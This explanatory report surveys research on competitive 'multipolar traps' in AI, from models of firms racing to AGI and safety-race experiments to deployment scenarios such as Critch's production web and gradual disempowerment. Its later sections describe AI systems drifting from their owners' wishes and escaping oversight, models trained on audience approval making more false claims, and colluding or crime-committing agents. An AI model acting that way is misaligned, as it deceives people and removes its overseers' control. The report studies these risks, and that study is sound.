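Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in disaster but delays its arrival. In their model, if the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

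Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below that size and negative above it, but they race even when it is negative. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): "Because other firms are racing." The same logic applies in Tan's "suicide region", where staying out of the race gives no protection from a catastrophe, but here the number of competitors can push firms into that region.

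Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the risk of doom only when there are fewer firms than the critical market size. When there are more, it increases the risk.

A toy example with invented figures, simpler than the paper's model, shows why this can happen. A working AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 1. If a firm wins, its risk of disaster equals the share of its budget that it puts into speed, so a firm that puts in 25% runs a 25% risk. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to build AGI on a small budget and one year on a large budget.

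| Firms | Risk of disaster, small budgets | Risk of disaster, large budgets | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 26% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | −0.24 |

With two firms, each expects to gain on average when AGI arrives, so both have a reason to hurry beyond their wish to beat each other. Larger budgets shorten the wait, which weakens this reason and lets the firms put a larger share of their budgets into safety. With four firms, each expects to lose on average, so each prefers delay and has a reason to spend less on speed. Larger budgets weaken this reason because AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does. With three firms, the average payoff is zero and neither effect occurs.

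Racing is still the best response for each of the four firms. With large budgets, a firm that races expects a discounted loss of 0.08, compared with 0.24 if it put nothing into speed while the other three kept racing.

In this example, splitting up an industry affects the risk of disaster more than budgets do. If one firm could produce AGI in a year by spending a pool of resources entirely on speed, the risk is 22% when two firms share that pool and 29% when ten do.

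This complicates proposals to limit the computing power available to developers. According to Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. To use this advice, a government would have to know whether its industry is above or below the critical size. In the toy example the critical size is three firms, but if each firm's loss from a disaster were nine times the prize, it would be just above two. The critical size therefore depends on the same disputed estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. Reducing the number of firms also increases their market power, which has harms of its own.

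Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider two other ways to ease the pressure to race. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more cautious. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI companies that ask for regulation may be acting out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone would relieve them of pressure to cut safety. One would expect firms in a multipolar trap to ask for such a rule.

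### What rivals can see of each other

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge about rivals is dangerous. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh come closer to the opposite conclusion in two models, because the firms in them can watch each other slow down and respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each stops for good. Every advance risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. If each firm can see at once when its rival stops, the race can't continue past the point where the danger of another step outweighs the profit. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too, because it has no reason to go on alone.

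When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may have to wait a long time for its rival to follow. In the meantime, it falls behind and remains exposed to disaster. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium.

Trust matters as well as visibility. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops racing. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

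Faster detection can do harm at intermediate levels of trust. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped risks less by waiting. Both firms are therefore tempted to stop second, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. If detection becomes faster still, that equilibrium returns.

In the second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk grows as that gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

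"Pacing" here means that both firms advance only as fast as safety does. Whether they do so depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh measure with a single number, the effective hazard. The two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, as in one of their examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
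|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, which both prefer to pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, while constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The first row is a deadlock. In the second row, the firms can be trapped. Both do better if they slow down together, but a firm that slows down when its rival never will loses its lead and gains only brief safety. As in the models of states, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain.

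In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how advanced its rival is, but AI companies have systems that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the progress. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race in secret for the whole lag, and it keeps the resulting lead permanently if the rival then races at the same speed.

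In the middle band, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the discount rate is 3 and the other figures are as before, the longest tolerable lag is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above the band, pacing can survive any lag, and below it, no amount of openness will sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest using outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

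The conflict with Armstrong and colleagues is partly about what the firms learn. A team that knows how far ahead it is can work out how many precautions it can drop and still win. A firm that knows its rival has slowed down can slow down too without falling behind. An inspector would probably reveal both who was ahead and who had slowed down, and the net effect would depend on whether the firms had any prospect of restraint to begin with. If they were in a deadlock, they would mainly learn how close the contest was.

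### Experiments with a simulated race

These models describe what firms would do if they calculated correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave. Participants were recruited online and paired, and each played a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 participants.

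In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. A player also earned more that round from Unsafe (2.4 if the rival chose Safe, 2 if the rival chose Unsafe) than from Safe (1 and 0.6, respectively). The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100, and tied players split it.

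Players who chose Unsafe raised their own risk of a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Between rounds, each player could see the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

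The incentives differ between the groups more than the percentages suggest. These are a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At 10%, two players who always race do slightly better than two who are always careful, so their racing is not a coordination failure. At 60% and 90%, two careful players do much better than two who race, but a player can win the whole prize at little risk by making a single Unsafe move against a careful rival.

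Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. The first was that people would behave differently at a maximum risk of 60% than at 90%, but there was no significant difference. The second was that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, would predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They later added the 10% group to test a prediction that differences would be larger at low risk. Players often chose Unsafe in all three groups, even at 90%.

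They then searched the data for other patterns. The most reliable was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had just played Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

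The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

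These patterns came from an exploratory search and need to be confirmed in a new experiment. They also don't establish cause, because a rival's last move depends on everything both players did before it. Two people may both play Unsafe in round six because of something that happened in round two.

A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but not the competition, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe paid at least twice as much as Safe in any given round, and some people might have chosen it just as often while working alone towards a fixed target. A group without rivals would have allowed that comparison. Careless players also risked setbacks only for themselves, whereas in the models racing is so dangerous because the damage is shared.

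In August 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han joined a larger group that had language models play the same game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven model versions and extended the race to as many as five players. Before interpreting any behaviour, they checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the answer labels could change how it played, even though the rules were the same.

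The models had no common strategy. Two models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found that the effect of adding competitors depended on the model.

Even a consistent effect would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs change with the size of the group. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player race, 1/3 with three players, 0 with four, and −0.2 with five. The results provide little evidence about how companies behave, and are useful mainly as a warning to researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for companies.

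### Testing for a race in the field

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom control which firms face competition, but they can check whether a firm responds to what its rivals do. If competition is forcing a company to cut its safety testing, the timing and size of the cuts should depend on its competitors' conduct. If they don't, competition is a less convincing explanation.

Political scientists have applied this test to the claim that American states compete for business by enforcing pollution laws leniently. States do much of the enforcing under several federal pollution laws, so a state that wants to attract factories can inspect them less often or punish fewer violations. Critics call the expected result a race to the bottom. Low enforcement alone wouldn't prove it, because a state may lack money or its voters may prefer lenient enforcement.

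*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined how states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000. It found that a state's enforcement depended on enforcement in the states with which it competed for investment, which meets the basic test for regulatory competition.

In a race to the bottom, states should cut inspections when competing states do, but not add inspections when those states add them. Suppose a state carries out 100 inspections a year. If competing states of the same size cut theirs to 80, the state should feel pressure to cut too, because it might otherwise lose investment. If they raise theirs to 120, the state is already the more attractive place to build and has no reason to follow. States that follow their neighbours in both directions may be copying what works or reacting to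 the same news from Washington. Konisky did not find the one-sided response expected in a race to the bottom.

If competition drives lax enforcement, the states most exposed to it should be the most likely to race. A companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007), found that they were not.

A later study by Konisky and Woods, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, looked at 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and found that states did respond in the lopsided way a race to the bottom predicts. For surface mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. The two studies cover different years and kinds of pollution, so the 2007 result may still be right for its own period, but it should no longer be cited as proof that the race to the bottom is a myth.

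For AI developers, the equivalent evidence would be a record of how long each company tested its systems, how many people it assigned to safety, and what it knew about its rivals at the time. In a race to the bottom, companies would shorten their tests after a rival shortened its own, but would not lengthen them again when a rival became more careful. The companies most at risk of losing customers should react most. Researchers would also have to rule out common causes, such as a new technique that made testing quicker for everyone. The data are much thinner than Konisky's, covering a handful of companies instead of fifty states, and only a few years of releases.

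The test can also miss a real coordination failure. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a developer might race at full speed from the start and never visibly react to anything, so the lack of a reaction doesn't rule out competition as the whole cause. To find out, an investigator would need to know how the developer behaved before it had serious rivals, or how it treats safety in work where it has none.

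## Competition among AI systems after they are deployed

A race between developers affects who builds an AI system first and how carefully. Competition may also cause harm later, once businesses, governments and individuals use such systems against one another. In this account, each system does roughly what its owner asks, but their combined effect is an outcome that none of the owners wanted.

### The production web

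Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He called it the production web, and it goes as follows:

1. Several software companies start selling a "management assistant" that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
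2. Firms that use it make deals faster. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.
3. Highly automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with robotic factories, they can soon keep going without any input from outside.
4. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering too, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous payoffs.
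5. Goods become very cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would have audited. Even the firms' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. People eventually agree that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live.

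Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves and stay in business. Countries with strict rules relax them or lose trade to countries with looser ones. Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. He gives the everyday example of a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front and even if one person wanders off for a while. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and posts as tkgilbert, explained that a market's structure accounts for such outcomes better than particular firms' choices do.

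If that is right, shutting down one reckless company would achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI systems with better aims. The story shows only that such an outcome is conceivable, and it depends on inefficient firms losing out quickly. One commenter objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Alexander also lists spare resources among the things that hold traps back.

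### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of story into a general argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

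In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, they lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what the economy produces.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on workers has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation, while one funded by oil can ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could put every government in the same position as the oil state. Police and soldiers can also check rulers by refusing orders, and replacing them with automated forces might remove that check. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

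Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one often just moves the problem. For example, if the state distributes the wealth that AI produces, people no longer depend on employers, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Competition speeds up people's loss of influence over AI systems as a whole. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to firms that don't, and a country that chooses not to use AI grows weaker than its neighbours. People may lose this influence even if each AI system carries out its instructions correctly.

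But only part of this is a multipolar trap. A ruler who no longer needs taxpayers may welcome their loss of influence and oppose a rule that restored it. The oil-state argument also applies without rivals, because a single world government living on AI revenue would have just as little reason to listen to its citizens. An agreement to automate more slowly would relieve the pressure on firms and states that automate reluctantly, but it wouldn't help people whose rulers are content with the situation.

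The evidence for the argument is mostly historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds a stage before people have to compete with autonomous systems, in which they lose ground to other people who work with AI assistants.

### Would the systems warn their owners?

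In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their owners want), asked why the shareholders in the story end up with nothing if every machine in the firm is working for them. A firm whose machines served its shareholders would automate, trade and expand as fast as the others, and still pay them its profits when they asked. Competition explains why firms produce and reinvest so much, but not why the proceeds stop benefiting anyone. An automated chief executive that served the shareholders would also warn the board of the coming disaster and seek a deal with other firms to prevent it. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story are simply misaligned.

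Critch answered by describing how a board might knowingly lose control. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make it harder to reach one.

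Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment, so the disagreement was partly about what that word means. They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by staying under human control. Christiano thought it would lose very little. Critch accepted that the loss was small in the long run but expected firms that ignored human values to pull ahead quickly in the early years.

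A small difference in how much human oversight slows a firm's growth could decide whether the firm keeps up with its rivals. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything, and the one without oversight grows by 10% a year. If oversight reduces the other firm's growth to 9.9%, it will still be 96% as large as its rival after 50 years. If oversight reduces its growth to 5%, it will be only a tenth as large.

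The two answers make different predictions for cases where only one of the faults is present. If Christiano is right, better alignment of each individual system should prevent most of the harm even in a fiercely competitive market, and a monopolist with badly aligned systems could still lose control of them. If Critch is right, owners will carry on even when they hear and believe the warnings. They are likely to cut back human review when their rivals do, but to welcome a law that requires every firm to keep it.

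Another commenter, who largely sided with Christiano, noted that a handful of governments have power over nearly all the companies involved, and would probably step in if trustworthy AI advisers told their leaders that everyone was about to die. But the commenter conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with such advice. Critch eventually described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment. The story is most plausible if both faults are present, since poor alignment gives the systems harmful aims and competition explains why their owners give them so much freedom.

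### Training models to win an audience

Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can become less honest as they get better at winning over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model being trained wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. Another language model played 20 different people, who each chose between the two versions, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the version that most of these simulated people preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

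They then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on new material, and used a language model to check the messages for falsehoods and other faults. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and fault | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with the fault before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
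| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Some sounded helpful, such as a claim that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description named no material. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased. The gains carried over to human readers, who chose the trained Llama's sales text over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons.

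The trade-off was less neat than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, which was Llama's, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which was Qwen's. Qwen's gain in vote share with that training method was about half as large. In sales, Qwen became less honest but won hardly any more customers. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

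El and Zou attribute the results to market competition, but their experiment has no comparison group without a rival. Training didn't involve a competing seller, because the audience always chose between two messages from the same model. A monopolist trying to sell more watch cases could use the same method and might get the same false claims. The results may therefore show what happens when a model learns to please people who can't check the facts, whether or not its owner faces competition.

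A better test would be to train some models on customers who buy the product or buy nothing, and others against a rival seller whose model was also improving. If dishonesty rose equally in both groups, competition would not be the cause.

One result does resemble a trap. When El and Zou had the two trained versions of each model compete in sales, the results were almost exactly even. So if every seller adopted such training, none would gain much on the others, and customers would see more false claims. The sellers would be trapped only if they also lost something by it, such as their customers' trust, which El and Zou did not measure.

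### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among groups of AI agents according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two delivery robots from one company might each wait for the other to go through a door.
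- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as the fish farmers did.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, for instance when pricing algorithms keep prices high.

Of these, only conflict can be a multipolar trap. The robots at the door need a convention about who goes first, and neither gains if the other is stuck. Colluding agents have solved their coordination problem at the expense of outsiders. Even conflict often isn't a multipolar trap, because one side may profit from it, as with threats and extortion.

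Miscoordination also needs different remedies from conflict and collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common standards can prevent much miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion arise because agents benefit from them, so agents may return to both despite safety training. That suggests enforcing rules from outside the agents, which raises the problem of who controls the enforcer.

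Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied this in a simulated town whose AI inhabitants belonged to three organisations. When one organisation ran the town honestly and blocked forbidden acts, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. A shared record that every organisation checked for itself prevented both problems in ten runs. However, the researchers helped design that record system, and their agents had no means of attacking it. Such a system can only block acts that somebody has defined in advance, such as theft, so it would do little against a slow drift like the production web.

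### When faithful systems fail to agree

Christiano's position is hardest to defend when both systems serve their owners well and still fail to reach a deal. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that neither alignment nor great intelligence rules this out. Torges compares it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to starting a nuclear war even though they regarded one as a catastrophe.

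Suppose two AI systems have to divide territory worth 100, and a war would leave each side with 10. One considers a 60–40 split fair and offers 40. The other has a fixed policy of refusing anything under 45, so that nobody can exploit it. It refuses, they fight, and each gets 10, although any split that gave each side more than 10 would have left both better off. A similar failure can occur when one system makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff because it has different assumptions about its opponents.

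Such mismatches are more likely between systems that different developers built separately. Torges compares these systems to people from different cultures. In some experiments, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

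More capable systems might not be able to solve this bargaining problem themselves, because they would first have to choose among rules that favour different sides, which is another bargaining problem. Torges thinks developers are better placed to agree on a rule in advance, because they can't yet tell which one would favour them. They could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system together. Once two developers have agreed on compatible systems, neither gains by backing out, so the agreement needs much less enforcement than a pact on the lake.

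The war in this example is a coordination failure, but it becomes a multipolar trap only if competition rewards stubbornness. That could happen if systems that refuse modest offers usually get better ones and owners replace their more flexible systems to keep up. Eventually every system would be too stubborn to reach agreements with the others, and an owner who went back to a flexible one would lose out in every negotiation.

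Responding to a similar scenario, a commenter on Critch's post said that an AI powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast a breakdown and warn them. To forecast one, the AI would have to predict how the other side's system would respond, which is harder when different developers built the two systems.

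## The objection that the concept explains too much

This report has used the idea of a trap to help explain a dead lake, a race between superpowers, thin safety testing and a war that neither side's machines had as a goal. These cases are so varied that the idea might fit any case. Critics of Alexander's essay have raised similar but not identical objections for years.

### Missing coordination as the normal state

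The AI researcher Richard Ngo made his case in a dialogue called *Meditations on Mot*. A character named Carl blames most of the world's suffering on Mot, a Canaanite god of death and drought, who stands for missing technology. His examples include incurable disease and childhood poverty, which good enough technology would have prevented. Carl's friend Allen protests that nothing is holding technology back. The world starts without it, and people develop it slowly because science is hard. Carl agrees, and asks why anyone should talk about missing coordination as if it were different.

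In Carl's view, ways of cooperating are inventions. The limited liability company did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine, and it makes no sense to blame Moloch for the centuries before either existed. Even when everyone can see a better arrangement, somebody has to work out who pays, write the terms and fix whatever goes wrong. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a single power that would look after human values everywhere. Carl thinks this picture misleads readers by making coordination look like a matter of putting someone in charge. Ngo would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop counting it as a cause.

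This objection works well against anyone who explains a bad outcome by a general lack of coordination. It works less well against traps, because in a trap anyone who acts alone is put at a disadvantage. Someone who invents a better wheel gets to use it, or at worst has wasted some time. An owner who runs the only filter on the lake loses money every month, and his rivals can use that against him. Ngo's dialogue leaves room for such cases. When regulators stifle research, Allen says, one can simply blame overregulation without bringing in Mot. One can likewise blame competition for a trap without treating the lack of coordination as a force of its own.

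Ngo's argument does matter for explaining why cases differ. If two lakes have identical farms but only one lake is polluted, the owners' temptation to pollute can't explain the difference, because it is the same at both. More likely, the clean lake has an inspector. Some of what looks like a trap between states may also be a lack of technology. Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout, for instance, would matter less if inspectors had better ways to detect cheating. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s depended on each country's ability to count the other's missile silos by satellite.

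One commenter on the dialogue answered that coordination failures still deserve their own category because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build. The satellite example shows that technologies also affect how people coordinate. The commenter had a better point about Las Vegas, which Alexander's essay treats as an example of waste and Ngo's dialogue presents as a feat of coordination. Ngo is using "coordination" for any orderly pattern of behaviour. In that sense, a market also coordinates the thousand fish farms, even as they kill the lake.

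### How fierce the competition has to be

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything else people value, but in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) he objects that people talk as if they already lived under it. They assume that competitors must sacrifice anything that stops them from becoming stronger, and conclude that everything has to get worse. He goes through Alexander's examples and finds that this mostly hasn't happened. Many employers pay more than the minimum wage. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike. Some American allies have spent so much less on defence than they could that the United States complained about it for years.

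His next post, *Perfect Competition*, lists what the textbook version requires, including many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, and full information. Under those conditions, the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and producers have nothing left to spend on anything else. The farmers' market is a common example, but Mowshowitz thinks even that is highly imperfect.

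The AI industry is further from perfect competition than a farmers' market is, because it has a handful of leading developers with different products, many secrets and enormous costs of entry. But a trap doesn't require perfect competition. It only requires that restraint put a competitor at a greater disadvantage than it can bear, which can happen with just two competitors in a contest for a single prize.

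Suppose that extra safety testing delays a product by a month. In an ordinary market where the product would have sold steadily for five years, the company loses about a sixtieth of its sales. If instead only the first of two companies to finish earns anything, and without the delay each is equally likely to finish at any moment in the same two-year period, a month's delay cuts the company's chance of winning from 50% to 46%. If the period is only two months long, its chance falls to 12.5%. In a winner-takes-all race, a short delay therefore greatly reduces a company's chance of winning only if the race is close. Anyone who argues that competition ruled out another month of testing has to show both that the winner would take most of the prize and that the rivals were nearly level.

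Mowshowitz also describes "super-perfect" competition, which is worse than perfect competition. Too many firms pay to enter a market because each expects to dominate it later, and then they can't break even or easily leave. His clearest example is ride-hailing apps. His optimism doesn't extend to advanced AI, because although people have held off ruthless competition so far, he doesn't expect that to work against an AGI. His objection therefore counts more against gloomy accounts of how companies behave today than against fears about what they might build.

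Jonah Wilberg defends the gloomier view in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (2025). He argues that critics who point to cooperation in the world haven't refuted this view unless they can show that the cooperation doesn't depend on temporary abundance. Alexander had compared the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when there is plenty to eat until the carcass is gone. Wilberg suggests that fossil fuels may be giving us a similar period of plenty. He could be right about the very long run, but his argument makes the theory hard to test, because any amount of cooperation today is compatible with it. It is also little help in predicting what a company will do this year.

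### Three disputed examples

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's essay lumps together problems caused by ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and human biology. Of these, only bad incentives can create a trap. One of Alexander's examples is an auction for a banknote in which the runner-up must also pay, so two bidders can push each other to bid far more than the note is worth. Nintil classes this as ignorance, since explaining the rules before the bidding starts would prevent it. Three of the other disputes are harder to settle.

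In Alexander's example, employers can't pay a living wage because rivals who paid less would drive them out of business. Nintil replies that sweatshop owners don't seem to care much about their workers, and if so, they prefer low pay. A good test is whether they would welcome a minimum wage that every factory had to pay. Owners who cared only about profit would vote against it unless their customers covered the cost. They would not be in a trap, even though any one of them who paid more would lose orders.

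The workers, however, might be in a trap. Each accepts a low wage because anyone who holds out for more would be replaced by someone who doesn't. If they all held out, they might all earn more, which is a reason to form a union. They would gain only if the higher wage didn't close the factories, and Nintil points out that sweatshops pay better than the other jobs available. Whether sweatshops are a trap therefore depends on whose choices we examine, and Alexander chose the group less likely to be in one.

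Early farming is another of his examples. It may have made people's lives worse for thousands of years, but it spread because farmers outcompeted foragers. Nintil blames ignorance about diet, together with beliefs that glorified war. To separate these explanations, we can ask what better knowledge would have changed. If a village could have eaten a more varied diet and still supported as many fighters, ignorance did the damage. If healthier living meant having fewer people, even a village that understood nutrition would have lost its land to a hungrier and more numerous neighbour, and that would be a trap. The answer may also have changed over time. Once farming had let the population grow, foraging could no longer feed everyone. The villages then had no better alternative to reach by agreement, because returning to the old life would have meant mass starvation.

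The lake example is also disputed. A LessWrong commenter observed that Alexander uses it against libertarians, while economists see it as a case for private ownership of fisheries. The arithmetic supports the economists. If every owner had a legal right to clean water, Steve would need the consent of 999 neighbours to pollute. Each would want at least $1 a month, so he would have to pay at least $999 to save $300, and would leave his filter on. A landlord who owned the whole lake and rented out the sites would also insist on filters, because each one adds $700 a month to the farms' combined profit.

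But the lake can lack property rights and still be a trap. The lack of property rights explains why owners don't pay for the damage they do, and creating those rights is one way out. Nintil proposes another, a court-enforced contract that takes effect only when all thousand owners have signed. One owner could refuse to sign until each of the others agreed to pay him $100 a month. The others would still make $600 each, and he would make $100,600. The lake would be just as clean and the total profit the same, but any owner could try this, and a court would have to decide whether the holdout had a right to pollute in the first place.

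Property rights also work best when the owner can collect compensation for damage. A developer whose system might cause a catastrophe arguably owes something to everyone it puts at risk, but after the worst catastrophes nobody would be left to collect. Tan's proposed bond avoids that problem because the penalty doesn't depend on a disaster happening first.

### Whether the term adds anything

Economists had terms for all this long before Alexander wrote. The waste is an externality. Clean water is a public good for the farms, meaning that no owner can keep the others from enjoying it. Paying for it is a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if everybody contributed but each member would rather leave it to the rest. The LessWrong commenter complained that the essay leaves readers unaware that a whole profession works on such problems, and gives them an illusion of understanding.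 The older terms also come with methods of calculation, which the name "Moloch" does not. An economist can calculate that each farm does its neighbours $999 of damage a month, and that a tax of that size would make every owner prefer a $300 filter.

Wilberg concedes that no single principle unites Alexander's examples, which makes his defence of the new term better than the usual one, that it names what all these problems have in common. In the examples he considers central, such as the rats and the ruthless companies, competitors die out or give way to less scrupulous ones. This doesn't happen in a single prisoner's dilemma, where two prisoners who inform on each other both get longer sentences but neither is replaced. Wilberg therefore models the trap as a prisoner's dilemma played repeatedly by a large population, in which those who do better multiply faster.

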